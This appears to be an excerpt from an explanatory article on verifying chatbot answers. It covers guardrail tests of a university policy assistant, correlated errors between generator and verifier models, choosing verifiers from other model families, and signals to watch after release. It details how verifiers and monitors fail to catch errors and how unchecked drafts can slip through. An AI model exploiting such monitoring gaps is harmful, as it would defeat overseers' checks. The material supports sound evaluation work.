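*Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. The assistant cites a university document for every substantive answer and is meant to refuse requests for course recommendations, speculation or personal data. One component screens the user's question, and another checks the draft answer and can replace it with a refusal.

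The researchers tested these guardrails on 30 questions. The assistant refused 12 of the 14 questions it should have refused. The other two were a request for speculation and a question about the Aiken campus, which it answered with material from the Columbia campus. It answered 14 of the 15 harmless questions. The researchers left the one other question out of these counts because the assistant had refused it only after finding no relevant text. In a separate check, two people read 20 answers and found no unsupported claims.

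| Error | Observed | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a question it should have refused | 2 of 14 (14%) | 39% |
| Answered a request for course recommendations | 0 of 5 | 45% |
| Left a harmless question unanswered | 1 of 15 (7%) | 28% |
| Made an unsupported claim | 0 of 20 | 14% |

The corresponding lower limit for the first row is 2.6%, so the test can't distinguish a guardrail that misses one forbidden question in 38 from one that misses more than one in three.

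Without the citation requirement, 2 of 20 answers contained unsupported claims, and with it none did, which is weak evidence that the requirement works. Torkian and Zhou acknowledge that their samples are small and that the difference isn't statistically significant. If 10% of answers contained unsupported claims either way, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time.

They also disclose that they developed their main set of 90 questions while tuning the system, although 40 further questions gave comparable results. They ran the tests with GPT-4o-mini, whereas their description of the system specifies GPT-4 Turbo. The university would need to repeat the test with the model it uses, because the errors a verifier has to catch depend on which model generates the text.

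*AndroidFlux* (2026) measured how large that dependence can be. A single verifier looked for the first mistake in phone tasks carried out by different models. It caught 70.1% of one model's mistakes but only 37.8% of another's, and weaker models tended to make more obvious mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also found that stronger generators' errors are harder to detect. An airline that upgrades its generator may get fewer errors, but its verifier may miss a larger share of them.

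### When two models make the same mistakes

If a generator makes an error in 10% of its answers and the verifier misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all answers contain an undetected error. This assumes that the verifier catches the generator's errors as often as it catches any others. If similar training makes it miss 60% of them, 6% of all answers contain an undetected error. A 60% miss rate is plausible for a model checking its own work, since *Self-Correction Bench* reported an average blind spot of 64.5%.

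Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

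A verifier doesn't have to answer the question itself, so shared wrong answers are only indirect evidence about it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to the verifier's: deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

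k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the pairs, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. An airline's fare rules are probably clearer, but they can be ambiguous too.

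Adding more checks by similar models therefore helps less than it seems to. If a verifier misses 10% of errors because it can never recognise one particular kind, a second run will miss the same errors, so the miss rate stays at 10% instead of falling to 1%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a less extreme theoretical example, in which half of the drafts are wrong, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two checks of the same wrong draft have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of approved answers are wrong in Han's model, about 20 times the 0.24% predicted by assuming that the checks are independent, because the errors that pass the early checks are the ones most likely to pass the later ones.

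### Choosing a verifier that errs differently

The best-supported remedy is to take the verifier from a different model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a verifier as

gain = (share of approved answers that are correct) − (share of all drafts that are correct).

For the hypothetical verifier in the first worked example, the gain is 4.45 percentage points (99.45% − 95%). Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when they checked answers from another model family. Verifiers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own answers but more useful for checking those of other families.

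Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar bias in judges that choose the better of two answers. After adjusting for answer quality, they found that all four families they tested favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

A verifier from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by testing how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together, which shows how many patterns of wording they share. They then scored each pair's shared wrong answers on ten other sets of questions, with 0 meaning chance and 1 the maximum. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so the least similar pairs still shared errors beyond chance, but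 about half as many. The study doesn't show that the differences in wording caused the reduction.

Measuring whether two models' answers differed in meaning did not help in that comparison. The score was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues, who also compared meanings and found that similar verifiers accepted more errors. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues looked at whether one model accepts another's wrong answer, rather than whether both models give the same wrong answer.

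Han recommends using a different kind of check or source of evidence, as well as a different model. Code that compares dates can't repeat a language model's misreading of a sentence. A verifier given the fare rules needs to rely less on its training, which may contain the same mistake that misled the generator. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least with factual recall, where a verifier without sources needs the same knowledge as the generator.

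The airline can measure the correlation without explaining it. It can run each candidate verifier on the same few hundred natural errors from its own generator and compare how many each one misses.

### What to watch after release

The test before release covers the questions, models and rules in use that month. If any of them changes, the test results may be out of date, and the statistical guarantee behind a cut-off may no longer hold. Staff can use five signals to find the fault.

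| Signal | Fault it can reveal | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in a random audit of delivered answers | The verifier has started to miss a kind of error | Add an exact check for it, raise the cut-off or change the verifier, then retest |
| Successful appeals against blocked answers | The cut-off is too strict, or the search misses the right record | Mend the search first, and lower the cut-off only if that isn't enough |
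| A change in the share of "not covered" verdicts | Customers are asking about something new, or records have gone missing | Approve a new record or restore the missing ones |
| Delivered answers that rely on expired claims | The code isn't checking dates, or the system holds an old copy of the store | Withdraw the claims at once, correct the code and contact affected customers |
| A change in response time | Drafts are failing repeatedly, sources have grown, or checks aren't running | Limit retries, shorten the records or restart the check |

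Staff have to choose answers for the audit at random, because complaints won't reveal an error that customers believe. In the first worked example, 0.55% of delivered answers were unsupported, so an audit of 300 would find one or two. If a new generator made errors that the verifier missed 60% of the time instead of 10%, the same audit would find about ten. A single audit that finds no unsupported answers proves little, since about one in five would find none even at the 0.55% rate.

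Appeals show where the verifier is too strict, but not how often, because most customers who get an unhelpful refusal never appeal. Staff should also read a random sample of stopped drafts, mixed with delivered ones so that they don't know which drafts the verifier stopped.

A sudden fall in "not covered" verdicts deserves as much attention as a rise. The airline may have filled a gap in its records, or the verifier may have begun to accept claims that the records don't mention. Faster responses may also indicate a problem. If the system delivers the draft whenever the verifier takes too long, an overloaded verifier makes the chatbot faster but lets unchecked drafts through, so the system should treat an unfinished check as a failed one.

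These tests only work if the system records each draft, verdict, action and version of the certified set. Carolina Guide logs every intermediate decision and output, so its staff can trace a bad answer back to the search, the draft or the guardrail.

### Why the rejection rate isn't enough

The easiest number to collect is the share of drafts that the verifier stops, since it requires no labels. With u as the share of unsupported drafts, a as the wrong approval rate and r as the wrong rejection rate, it equals

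(1 − a)u + r(1 − u).

Very different combinations of u, a and r give the same result. The table shows three cases with 10,000 drafts each.

| | Original verifier | Stops drafts at random | After a change of generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported drafts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Supported drafts stopped | 475 | 879 | 450 |
| Unsupported drafts stopped | 450 | 46 | 475 |
| All drafts stopped | 925 | 925 | 925 |
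| Unsupported drafts delivered | 50 | 454 | 525 |

A dashboard would show a steady 9.25% in all of these cases. In the last case, the generator makes twice as many errors and the verifier misses just over half of them, so customers get more than ten times as many bad answers as before.

The database system withheld 43.7% of its model's wrong answers, but it also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls. Those controls may not represent all its correct answers, but the figures suggest that the system was only a little more likely to withhold a wrong answer than a right one. Someone who saw only how many answers it withheld might have thought it was screening them carefully.
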